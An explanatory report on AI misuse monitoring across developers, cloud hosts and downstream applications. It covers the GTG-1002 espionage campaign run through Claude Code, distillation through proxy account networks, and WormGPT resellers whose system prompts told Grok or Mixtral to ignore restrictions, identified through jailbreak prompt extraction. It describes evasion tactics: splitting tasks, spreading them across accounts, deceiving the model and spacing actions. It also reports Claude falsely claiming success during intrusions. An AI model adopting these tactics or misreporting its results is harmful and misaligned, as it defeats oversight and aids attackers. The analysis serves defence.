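# Monitoring misuse of AI models across developers, cloud hosts, partners and downstream applications

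## Who can see what when someone uses an AI model

Misuse monitoring means detecting people who use a released AI model to do harm. Software checks incoming requests, staff investigate those it flags, and someone closes the account if they confirm misuse. This is simplest when one company trains the model, runs it and sells it directly to users. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest developers, also sell their models through cloud companies, and many other firms build products on top of them. A developer therefore sees some of its model's use in full, some in part and some not at all.

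*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examines what a developer should do when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. One step is monitoring, which the paper argues must cover the developer's own systems, partner companies (as Microsoft is to OpenAI), compute providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Google Cloud, and possibly applications that others build on the model, such as Slack or the tutoring program Khanmigo. For each of these, the developer must also ask whether the other company runs its own copy of the model or uses an API to send requests to someone else who runs it.

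One proposal is for the developer to keep a record of which organisations have access to the model, how they access it, whether any of them holds the complete model, and where it runs. The developer would also work out secure ways to share data with those organisations, so that security teams can get the information they need.

Keeping the record looks like the easier job, since a developer knows to whom it has given a copy of its model. It knows much less about its customers' customers. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that users of downstream applications are harder to identify than paying users, and that identifying them may require customer checks and data-sharing policies. Sharing the data is probably harder still, because one company has to give another information about its customers, some of whom will have chosen their supplier because it promised not to do that. The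 paper leaves out models that anyone can download, because the restrictions it recommends are "largely unenforceable" for them.

### What happens to a request

A trained model is, in practical terms, a very large set of numbers called its weights. Anyone with the weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model. Running it on text to get an answer is called inference, and whoever controls the machines that do this is the host. Those machines must ordinarily hold the text in readable form while they compute the answer, which is why it matters so much who the host is. The host's employees may not be able to read the text, however, because a cloud company can set up its systems so that software processes a prompt without any staff having access to it.

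Most users never have a copy of the model's weights. Their software sends an API request to the host and gets an answer. The request contains the prompt, which is the content, and a key that identifies the account to bill. The host can also see metadata, such as the account, the time, the network address and the number of requests that day. The host can use metadata to detect that an account has suddenly started sending ten times its usual traffic from a new country, but not to learn what the traffic is about.

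A classifier sorts content first. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, from AWS, defines a classifier as an algorithm that processes a model's inputs and outputs and assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft formed in 2023, describes several ways to build one. A company can instruct an ordinary language model to label texts as harmful or harmless, which is easy to set up but gets expensive as traffic grows. It can train a specialized model, which usually costs less to run and can check an answer while the main model is still producing it. Or it can use a linear probe, a small program that examines the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it works. Probes are cheap to run and can sometimes detect a problem when the text looks harmless.

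Only the party that runs the model can examine its activations. A company that uses the model through an API can run text classifiers on the inputs and outputs, but it cannot fit a probe to the activations. The developer has the same difficulty when another company hosts its model. O'Brien and colleagues noted that checks inside the computation may then require close collaboration with the host.

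Abuse monitoring combines a classifier with keeping records for a limited time, looking for repeat offenders, and acting on the findings. OpenAI logs API use for abuse monitoring by default. The logs may contain prompts and answers, as well as data derived from them, such as classifier results. OpenAI keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people.

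Some customers, particularly those that handle health or financial records, do not want a supplier to keep their text for even a day. Zero data retention is meant for these customers. The host processes the request and then stores neither the prompt nor the answer. At OpenAI, a customer needs approval for this arrangement and then becomes responsible for keeping its own users within OpenAI's policies. OpenAI also offers a looser option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which leaves customer content out of the abuse logs but lets the customer keep using features that need storage.

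The classifiers still run under both options. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems check each interaction as it happens. Anthropic keeps its classifier results under comparable arrangements so that it can enforce its usage policy. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI retains the image for manual review whatever the customer's settings. However, the developer can no longer reread earlier text in light of later text.

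### One request, four routes

Suppose someone wants help growing a dangerous pathogen and puts the question to a model.

When someone uses the developer's own API, the developer is also the host, so it can see the person's account, network address, question and answer, and the time of the request. OpenAI says its systems sort requests to GPT-5 by level of risk, and that the activity that can currently get an individual user blocked is suspicious biology or chemistry. It may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and send nothing if the request fails them. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high risk levels, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If they continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it ends the organisation's access to the model. The weak point is identity, because the email address and payment card used to sign up may belong to somebody else.

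If the person uses a study-help application instead, they log in and type the question there. The application adds its own instructions and sends everything to the developer under its own account. The developer still hosts the model and runs its classifiers on the question, but the account on record belongs to a software company with perhaps a hundred thousand users. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* leaves identity checks to the application. It recommends that users register and log in, possibly through an existing account such as Gmail or LinkedIn, and adds that asking for a credit card or ID card lowers the risk further.

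The application can send the developer a "safety identifier", a fixed code for each user. OpenAI advises creating the code by hashing the user's username or email address, which means passing it through a function that always gives the same output for the same input and is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then tell that the same person asked about growth media on Monday and aerosols on Thursday without learning who that person is, though the application can match the code to a name. When OpenAI is confident of a violation, it can block that code without blocking the application's other users.

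But OpenAI only recommends these identifiers and does not require them. If an application sends none, the developer can only act against the application's whole account, and innocent users lose their service along with the guilty one. OpenRouter, a service that passes its customers' requests on to many different models, warns that it forwards requests without a user identifier under one identity for the whole account, so a block that one person triggers can affect everybody. Even a block on a single user works only while the application stops that person from signing up again under another address.

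When a customer uses a model through a managed service, the developer does not receive the customer's requests. The best-documented example is Amazon Bedrock, through which AWS sells other companies' models. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the developer delivers its model to AWS, and AWS copies the developer's software into a separate account, one per developer in each region. The Bedrock team owns and operates that account, and the developer cannot access it. The pathogen question is therefore processed on AWS's machines and never reaches the developer.

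AWS has the customer's account details and the metadata, and it may run classifiers on the content. If they find something, AWS may email the account holder to ask for an explanation and may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock, according to a later edition of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The earlier edition allowed AWS to share classifier metrics with the developer, but not prompts or answers. These metrics might show the developer that a certain kind of request is becoming more common on Bedrock, but they wouldn't identify the customers or include their conversations.

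The person may instead download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and run it on their own computer. The user is then also the host, and no company sees the question. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse such questions, but this training gives weak protection. The Frontier Model Forum points to research in which further training on harmful examples, sometimes only dozens of them, rapidly undid it. Existing copies will keep working even if the developer takes the model off its website.

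Whether a model runs on a private machine matters more here than whether its weights are published. AWS also offers OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on Bedrock, and requests to them pass through AWS's machines like any others, so AWS could in principle monitor them just as closely. In practice, when AWS's classifiers flag traffic to OpenAI's other models, AWS keeps that traffic for up to 30 days, but it exempts the gpt-oss models from this rule. Renting bare computing power and installing an open-weight model on it falls somewhere between using a private machine and using a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggested in an appendix that compute providers could serve as an extra checkpoint in such cases.

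The table compares the four routes under typical arrangements. Contracts change them, sometimes a good deal.

| Route | End user's identity | Metadata | Content | Patterns across accounts | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's API | Developer, as far as the sign-up details are true | Developer | Developer; under zero data retention, only its automated checks, at the time of the request | Developer, across its own accounts | Developer |
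| Downstream application on that API | Application; the developer gets at most a hashed identifier | Application, for each user; developer, for the application's account | Application and developer | Application, among its own users; developer, across applications, and down to single users only where it gets identifiers | Application, for one user; developer, for one identifier or the whole application |
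| Managed model service | Cloud provider, for its direct customer | Cloud provider | Cloud provider's automated systems, and its staff for some models; not the developer | Cloud provider, within its own service; the developer gets summary figures at most | Cloud provider |
| Open-weight copy on the user's own machine | Nobody but the user | Nobody but the user | Nobody but the user | Nobody | Nobody |

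These routes can also be combined. If the company running the study-help application buys access to its model through Bedrock, that company can identify the student and AWS can identify the company, but the model's developer can't identify either.

The cloud company that bills a customer does not determine which arrangement applies. Anthropic sells its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the "data processor" for each, a legal term for the company that handles data on a customer's behalf. Amazon is the processor on Bedrock, while Anthropic is the processor on Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry. Google Cloud offers one version that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages, and the processor differs accordingly. The legal role does not by itself prove whose machines do the computing, but it is a better guide to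 who holds the data than the name on the bill.

Developers can also attach monitoring terms to a particular model. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention of prompts and answers for its most capable models, which it calls covered models, on every platform that offers them, including other companies' clouds. The terms on who holds the text and who may read it can change quickly. When Claude Fable 5 reached Bedrock in June, AWS made customers agree to share their data with Anthropic. Under the later terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps and reviews the data without passing it on. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention on certain models from a particular customer, with written notice, if it reasonably needs to do so to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep the content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it.

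### Seeing, connecting and stopping

When people say that a company "monitors" its model, they tend to conflate three abilities: seeing a request, connecting it with other requests, and stopping the person who sent it. On the developer's own API, one company usually has all three. Elsewhere, different parties hold different abilities.

A stored conversation that an investigator can open a week later reveals much more than a classifier that checks a prompt and keeps no copy. Even the full text doesn't always show whether a request is misuse. A question about growing a pathogen may come from a vaccine laboratory, and the application or cloud provider that signed the customer up is often better placed to know that than the developer whose classifier flagged it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that human reviewers may be better than software at judging such ambiguous cases, but notes that they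 are slow and that their access to users' text raises privacy problems.

Monitors need to link a user's interactions because a careful person will not ask for everything at once. Our would-be pathogen grower, for example, could break the question into thirty smaller ones that a biology student might plausibly ask. The Frontier Model Forum says users can evade classifiers built on prompted language models by splitting a task into steps that look harmless or by spreading it over several accounts. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that harmful intentions often become clear only when someone views several interactions together, and that its existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately. O'Brien and colleagues warned that patient attackers may space their actions so far apart that defenders fail to link them. If a developer deletes its logs after 30 days, that roughly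 limits how far back anyone can look.

Now suppose that ten of the thirty questions go through the developer's API, ten through the study-help application and ten through Bedrock. The developer has twenty of them, under two accounts with no obvious link, and AWS has the other ten. Neither company is negligent, but neither has enough of the questions to act on. Connecting all thirty would require the companies to share data, which the 2023 proposal includes in addition to record-keeping.

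More data can also make monitoring harder, and O'Brien and colleagues list data overload among the difficulties. A security team that receives logs from every partner, cloud and application has more to search and more false alarms to clear, and analysts who see too many false alarms begin to dismiss real ones. A developer could therefore widen its coverage and still get worse at detecting misuse, unless its tools for sorting the data improved at the same pace.

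A developer that can't see a partner's traffic may still be able to stop misuse if its contract obliges the partner to restrict the model or switch it off on request. O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers write such terms for any partner that holds the weights. The application in the example, by contrast, knows its user well and can close the account in a minute, but the same person can carry on through another application that afternoon.

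The more anyone can see and connect about how a model is used, the more precisely they can stop misuse. *Deployment corrections* lists measures ranging from blocking a single user, to limiting the number of requests or removing particular features, to taking the model off the market. A developer that cannot pick out the individual responsible has to use a broader measure, which also affects people who did nothing wrong. O'Brien and colleagues expected developers to hesitate over broader measures for a commercial reason too, because a shutdown can break customers' products and send those customers to a competitor.

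## A spying campaign on the developer's own service

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts using Claude Code, its tool that lets Claude write and run code for a user. Two months later it published its findings in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the activity, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labelled GTG-1002. The group had used Claude to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

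Anthropic ran the model and held the accounts, so it could itself see, connect and stop the misuse. It did all three, but by then the group had been attacking for up to two weeks, and much of the group's activity was outside Anthropic's view.

### Detection and response

Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, gave the fullest account of the detection in testimony to Congress on 17 December 2025. The transcript is in House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said Anthropic runs several automated detection systems, including classifiers for cyber misuse and YARA rules, which are patterns that security teams write to recognise malicious code. One of these systems raised an alert, though he did not say which, and staff began investigating immediately. Anthropic's report adds only that the sustained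 nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, which suggests that the group's activity over time revealed it more than any single request did.

Graham said this happened within two weeks of the group's first confirmed offensive activity. When Representative Seth Magaziner asked why it had taken so long, Graham replied that the group had hidden where its traffic came from, split the work into pieces that each looked harmless, and deceived the model about their purpose. The two weeks start from the earliest attack Anthropic could later confirm, so the true delay was longer if Anthropic missed any earlier activity.

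Two weeks is a long time compared with how fast this campaign moved. In one example from the report, Claude took one to four hours to find a weakness in a target's systems, write code to exploit it and get in, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude extracted and sorted the contents of a database in two to six hours.

After the alert, Anthropic spent ten days working out how far the campaign extended, using Claude to help analyse the data. Investigators banned accounts as they identified them, so the group may have kept some for part of that time. They also notified affected organisations and coordinated with authorities. Anthropic has not published the number of accounts, though Graham described a network of many accounts. The company later improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks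 earlier.

GTG-1002 was one of hundreds of cases. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of a later Anthropic study, reports that Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity in that study. Both figures cover only the misuse that Anthropic caught.

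### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic could see much more than the group's questions because an agent such as Claude Code works in a loop. The model requests a command, software on the user's side runs it, and the result goes back to the model as new input. When the group's tools scanned a network or queried a database, any output the model needed for its next step therefore passed through Anthropic's service. This let Anthropic follow an intrusion from the first scan to the sorting of stolen data. Anthropic could also tell when Claude made mistakes, such as reporting that it had obtained passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery.

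The timing of the requests was also informative. At its peak the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in the blog post accompanying the report, and corrected it the next day.) Anthropic's logs also showed when the operators worked. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, describes a group that mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Graham also mentioned lunch breaks. The largely automated operation still depended on people's working hours because the model needed a person's approval at perhaps four to six important points in each hacking campaign.

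Far more data went into Claude than text came out, which Anthropic took as another sign that the model was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

Anthropic could also compare accounts, because it hosted all the ones the group used. The group ran separate instances of the model under different accounts for different parts of the attacks and different targets, so a monitor that looked at one account at a time might have seen only routine security testing. Anthropic has not explained publicly how it linked the accounts. In attributing the campaign to China, Graham cited technical evidence from the network that the group used to disguise its traffic. The group's targets and working hours also pointed to China.

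None of this required Anthropic to know the operators' names, which users can hide. Huang reports in *China Says It Has Found Security Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's Claude Code* that Anthropic restricts access to Claude in China, yet many researchers and engineers there use it through overseas proxies. A developer can try to learn more through the software it installs on users' computers. Huang reported in July 2026 that a Chinese government-run database of software flaws had accused several versions of Claude Code of sending users' location and identity to remote servers without consent. An Anthropic employee, responding to similar allegations on Reddit, said the code was part of an experiment, begun that March, to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to prevent Claude's abilities from being copied into rival models. The experiment came too late to help with GTG-1002. Collecting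 more data can also lead to warnings against the software, as it did when the Chinese agency advised people to uninstall or update Claude Code.

### What the 80 to 90 per cent figure measures

Anthropic's best-known claim about the campaign is that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work independently. The company based this estimate on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. In his written testimony, Graham said the remaining 10 to 20 per cent consisted of human operators reviewing Claude's output and directing the model.

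On that description, the figure is a share of the work that went through Claude. It appears to leave out the group's work building the framework, the software that assigned tasks to Claude and connected it to hacking tools. Klein told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human work. The operators may also have spent hours planning or checking Claude's results by hand without sending Anthropic any requests. A developer can measure how long its model worked and how often someone gave it instructions, but it has to guess what people did in between.

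The same caution applies to Graham's preliminary estimate that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator. These numbers probably describe the group's use of Claude reasonably well, but they are a much weaker guide to how much human labour the espionage took overall.

### Where the view ended

The framework ran outside Anthropic's service. It tracked each attack's progress and combined the results of many sessions, so the group could see its whole campaign, while Anthropic had to reconstruct it from the traffic. Anthropic could see which tools Claude used, mostly ordinary open-source programs such as network scanners and password crackers, but not tools that the operators ran without Claude.

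Anthropic also could not see activity on other companies' models. "We only have visibility into Claude usage," it wrote, but added that the case probably reflected how attackers use other frontier models too. Anthropic could not establish this from Claude's logs, though it may well be true. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it strange for a Chinese state group to choose a closely watched American model when it had access to private ones, and suggested that the group wanted people to notice. The group may also have used other models alongside Claude, and Anthropic would have had no way of knowing. Anthropic shared technical indicators with other AI developers so that they could check for similar campaigns on their own services.

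Anthropic had the least information about the victims' networks. It saw them only through what the tools sent back to Claude and through Claude's own reports, which were sometimes false. It therefore needed others to establish several important facts.

| Question | What Anthropic had | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did an intrusion succeed? | Tool results and Claude's claims of success | The victim, from its own system records |
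| What did the group take, and how much did it matter? | Data that passed through Claude, and Claude's ranking of its intelligence value | The victim |
| Did the group also get in without using Claude? | No direct evidence | The victim |
| Did the group keep its access after the bans? | Signs that the operators had passed access to other teams | The victim, or investigators working on its network |
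| Who were the operators? | Network infrastructure, working hours and choice of targets | Government agencies with intelligence of their own |

Anthropic says its investigation "validated" a handful of intrusions, but it hasn't explained how. The confirmation may have come partly from the organisations it notified or from the authorities. In its published account, Anthropic doesn't distinguish what they told it from what it found in its own logs, and it names no victims. Some early coverage confused attempts with successes. CyberScoop reported in its opening sentence that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had said only that the group targeted about that many.

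Congress added little independent evidence. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) relied on Anthropic's disclosures and public reporting when it wrote to the company's chief executive in November. At the hearing, Representative Dale Strong asked what the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency can see when someone misuses AI tools in this way. Graham replied that he was not familiar with the specifics.

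The gap also limited what Anthropic could stop. Closing the accounts kept the group from using Claude through them, but it did not remove the access the group had already gained to victims' systems. In the database example from Anthropic's report, Claude created a hidden user account so that the operators could return later. Only the victim, or someone with access to its systems, could remove that account. Anthropic's notifications were therefore necessary to stop the campaign, and their value depended on how quickly the recipients acted.

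### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers complained almost immediately that Anthropic had published too little. They mainly objected that it had left out indicators of compromise, traces such as network addresses, domain names or file fingerprints that defenders can search for on their own systems. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that investigators usually include such evidence when they report an intrusion. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who objected that defenders had not received a single indicator. BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical details of the attacks and got no answer.

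Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, argued that the report contained nothing defenders could act on and that existing security products could already detect the techniques it described. Anthropic had conceded part of this, writing in the report that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Graham also told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign produced no fundamentally new attack techniques. Anthropic's argument was about speed and scale, and familiar techniques can do more damage when one operator can use them against many targets at once.

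Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign. But she said it was still unclear which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had to step in and how reliable the results were. She thought prompts, code samples and examples of failure would have helped.

Klein replied in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, and did not want to give them to the general public. This is a fair answer to the complaint that nobody could use the findings, at least for those partners. It doesn't help an outside researcher who wants to check whether the campaign happened as Anthropic described. Even a full set of indicators would leave the 80 to 90 per cent estimate unverified, because that depends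 on usage logs that Anthropic holds. Easterly's request was closer to what outsiders would need. Anthropic is the main source of evidence because it has an excellent view of its own service, but it also sells the model and recommends it for cyber defence.

Anthropic has since published more in its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which names malware and internet domains in some cases and has a section for indicators of compromise. For a suspected Russian espionage group, it also refers readers to a Microsoft report on the same method of stealing data and delivering malware. Outsiders can compare these details with their own findings. Anthropic also writes in the report that GTG-1002's way of operating has spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

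## Resellers and applications built on an API

In the GTG-1002 case, the people misusing Claude operated the accounts themselves. When a company builds a product on a model, the company holds the account, and the developer has no direct dealings with the product's users.

Suppose the study-help application from the earlier example grows to a million users. All their questions reach the developer through the company's server, so the developer sees the company's network address, key and payment details, which are the same for every student. If one student starts sending five hundred questions a day, the developer is unlikely to notice, because the application may be sending millions.

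The developer still receives the questions, and usually each conversation in full. Anthropic's *Create a Message*, the reference page for its main API, describes conversations as "stateless", so the application has to resend the earlier messages with each new one. But the developer can't tell from the text alone whether two conversations came from the same student. If a student asks thirty questions about growing a pathogen in one conversation, the developer sees them together, but if the student starts a new conversation for each question, they appear to come from thirty students.

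### A code for each user

The usual remedy is a code for each user, such as OpenAI's safety identifier. OpenAI suggests hashing the user's username or email address, or sending a session ID for visitors who have not logged in. Anthropic has a similar optional field, `user_id`, which accepts a hash or another opaque string. Anthropic tells developers to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers, and says it may use the code to help detect abuse.

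The code is pseudonymous, not anonymous, because anyone who obtains the application's records can match it to a name. Hashing an email address also gives weak protection if the application uses a common hash function and adds no secret value, because someone who suspects a particular person can hash that person's address and see whether the result matches.

A developer could in principle use the same method to recognise one person in two applications, but it can't rely on this, because OpenAI lets one application hash email addresses and another hash its internal user numbers. The codes also don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so if an application sends them with text requests but not with image requests, OpenAI can't connect the two.

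A code lets the developer cut off one student instead of a million. However, OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock a code that it has blocked for a serious violation. A biologist whom OpenAI blocks by mistake therefore depends on the application to issue a new code, but the application could also issue one to a user whom OpenAI was right to block.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary suspension for suspected hacking. If the application sends codes that identify its users, OpenAI may suspend only the user involved, after human review and warnings. OpenAI acknowledges that these checks will occasionally flag legitimate security research. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask for access back before the seven-day suspension ends.

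This depends on the application being honest, because only the application knows who its users are. A dishonest one could send the same code for everybody, invent a new code for every conversation, or give a blocked customer a new one. The developer might notice crude tricks, such as a million codes that each appear only once, but would have trouble catching a more careful application. Honest applications have a good reason to cooperate, since otherwise they can lose their whole account over one user's misuse, but that reason doesn't apply to an application that exists to help people misuse a model.

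Some requests also pass through a gateway, a service that gives applications a single connection to many developers' models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how applications can send a code identifying the user through Vercel's gateway to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. OpenRouter, another gateway, forwards a hash of the code instead of the original. This protects users if a careless application sends plain email addresses, but it probably also prevents the developer from matching the hash with a code that the same application sends directly.

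Anthropic is testing a more detailed system. With *Create User Profile*, an application can register a customer and link requests to the customer's profile. The profile can include the customer's country, sign-up date, account status, hashed email address and real name. It can also identify the customer as a company to which the application resells Claude, so reselling does not in itself breach Anthropic's rules.

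Anthropic can attach "trust grants" to a profile, and its example includes one for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *User Profiles* also describes a link that the application can pass to a customer who wants to enrol in a program. A security firm could presumably get permissions this way that the application's other customers lack, which would give applications something in return for the data. But applications can omit the details, and Anthropic says it does not verify what they report about their customers.

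### Copying Claude through proxy services

Anthropic's best-documented trouble with resellers involved companies that wanted to copy its model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Training one model on the output of a stronger one is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic said these three had violated its terms of service and its ban on access from China.

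Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 (less than one per cent of the total) to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

These figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily produce that many, so a monitor that checked each account separately for heavy use might have missed most of them. But the number varied widely. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each averaged several thousand exchanges or more.

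The labs got access through commercial proxy services, which hold accounts with Western developers and resell access to them. Anthropic calls these services' networks "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each one it bans. The networks spread requests across Anthropic's API and other companies' clouds. One network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic therefore had to find one customer's traffic across many accounts and separate it from that of other customers using the same accounts.

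User codes would not have helped here, because the proxy service would have supplied them. Anthropic instead compared IP addresses (the network addresses requests come from), other request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent matching traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic says request metadata led it to particular DeepSeek researchers and, in Moonshot's case, matched the public profiles of senior staff. It doesn't explain which metadata could identify individuals. For MiniMax, it checked the timing of the traffic against the company's public product plans.

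The content of the prompts also helped, once Anthropic could see them in bulk. A single prompt for Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks ordinary, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of such a prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek had Claude take a finished answer and write out the reasoning that might have led to it, which is useful for teaching another model to reason. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and produce "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents and party leaders.

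Anthropic says that in some cases unnamed "industry partners" had observed the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. It doesn't say which of the three campaigns they corroborated, or how many of the 16 million exchanges came through clouds where it may not have been the host. That same month, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek and others were using "obfuscated" techniques to copy its models, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). OpenAI's complaint makes the general accusation more credible, but it doesn't confirm Anthropic's numbers.

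The three labs had not replied publicly or to journalists when TechInformed published its article. So the public had only Anthropic's version, without the account records needed to check it. Anthropic also has its own interests, and it used the report to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

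A host is still well placed to link accounts, and shared payment methods are fairly good evidence that two accounts belong together. The exchange counts deserve more caution because Anthropic had to decide which requests came from whom when labs and unrelated customers shared accounts, and it hasn't published its method.

Stopping the copying was harder than finding it. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't say how soon after detection it closed the accounts, or whether it left some open to monitor them. It has since tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most. It is also sharing technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities,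 and working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training a rival model.

In September, Anthropic accused Chinese labs of diverting their customers' prompts to Claude and presenting the answers as their own, and of exposing sensitive military and government data in the process, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). If this is true, some people were using Claude and sending their prompts to Anthropic without knowing it.

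### Two chatbots sold to hackers

A reseller can also build misuse into its product. WormGPT, a chatbot without the usual safety restrictions, went on sale on a hacking forum in June 2023. Its creators closed it that August, after a journalist identified one of them, but other sellers kept using the name. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, examined two later versions for the security company Cato Networks. "xzin0vich" had advertised one in October 2024, and "keanu" the other in February 2025. Customers used both through the messaging service Telegram, where xzin0vich's channel had about 7,500 members.

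Simonovich gained access to both chatbots. Each wrote a phishing email and a script for stealing passwords from a Windows 11 computer. He then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, to find out which models the sellers were using. He wanted to see the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application sends with a user's question.

Keanu's chatbot identified itself as Grok, a model made by xAI. Simonovich concluded that the seller was using xAI's API with a system prompt that instructed Grok to ignore its restrictions. The instructions for xzin0vich's chatbot told it not to answer as "the standard Mixtral model". Mixtral is made by the French company Mistral AI. The chatbot also reported technical details that fit Mixtral, such as using two "experts", or specialised parts of the network, for each piece of text. Simonovich had "high confidence" that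 it was Mixtral.

A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence, because a model can repeat published specifications or make them up. The leaked instructions are better evidence, since the seller had little reason to name the wrong model in text that customers weren't supposed to see. Simonovich is therefore probably right about both models, but his claim about the Grok API is less certain. xAI had published the weights of its first Grok model in 2024, so the name alone doesn't prove who ran it. However, that early model was very large and not trained for conversation, which makes the API more likely.

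If keanu did use xAI's API, xAI was in a good position to detect the misuse. The application would have had to send its instructions along with customers' questions, so xAI would have repeatedly received text telling Grok to break its own rules, probably from the same account. That should be easier to spot than one pathogen question among a million homework questions. xAI could also have closed the account without harming innocent users, because everyone using the application had come for an "uncensored" hacking tool.

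It could not have identified them, though. Dave Tyson of Apollo Information Systems, in Security Boulevard's *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral Have Emerged* (2025), called this kind of setup "a barrier of isolation between the AI and actual user". The seller could also have opened another xAI account or switched to another model, and the customers on Telegram might not have noticed. A simple search for the leaked system prompt might not have worked for long either, since Simonovich got a different one from the chatbot a few days later.

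Mistral's options depended on where xzin0vich's copy of Mixtral was running, which Simonovich doesn't establish. Mistral publishes Mixtral's weights, so the seller could have run the model privately or paid any of several companies to host it. Simonovich thought the seller had probably trained the model further on criminal material. That would make it somewhat more likely that the seller ran it privately, but Simonovich inferred the extra training only from the chatbot's behaviour.

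| Where the model ran | What its developer could see | Who could cut off the model |
|---|---|---|
| Grok on xAI's API, as Simonovich concluded | The seller's account, instructions, and customers' questions and answers, but not who the customers were | xAI |
| Mixtral on Mistral's API | The same, for Mistral | Mistral |
| Mixtral on another company's API | Nothing directly | The company hosting it |
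| Mixtral on a machine the seller owned or rented | Nothing | The seller, or the owner of a rented machine |

Telegram could have removed either chatbot, regardless of where the model was running. Neither xAI nor Mistral answered CyberScoop's questions before it published *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral*, so it isn't clear whether either company had noticed the sellers or acted against them. Cato found the chatbots by searching hacking forums and getting access as a customer would. An AI developer could do the same, then search its own logs for the conversations its investigators had just had.

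### Should developers police end users?

There is a reasonable case for making developers responsible for the people who use applications built on their models. A developer can compare requests across all the applications it serves, while an application's operator can see only that application's requests. A start-up with five employees is also unlikely to have anyone who investigates misuse. On this view, developers should insist on knowing who every end user is.

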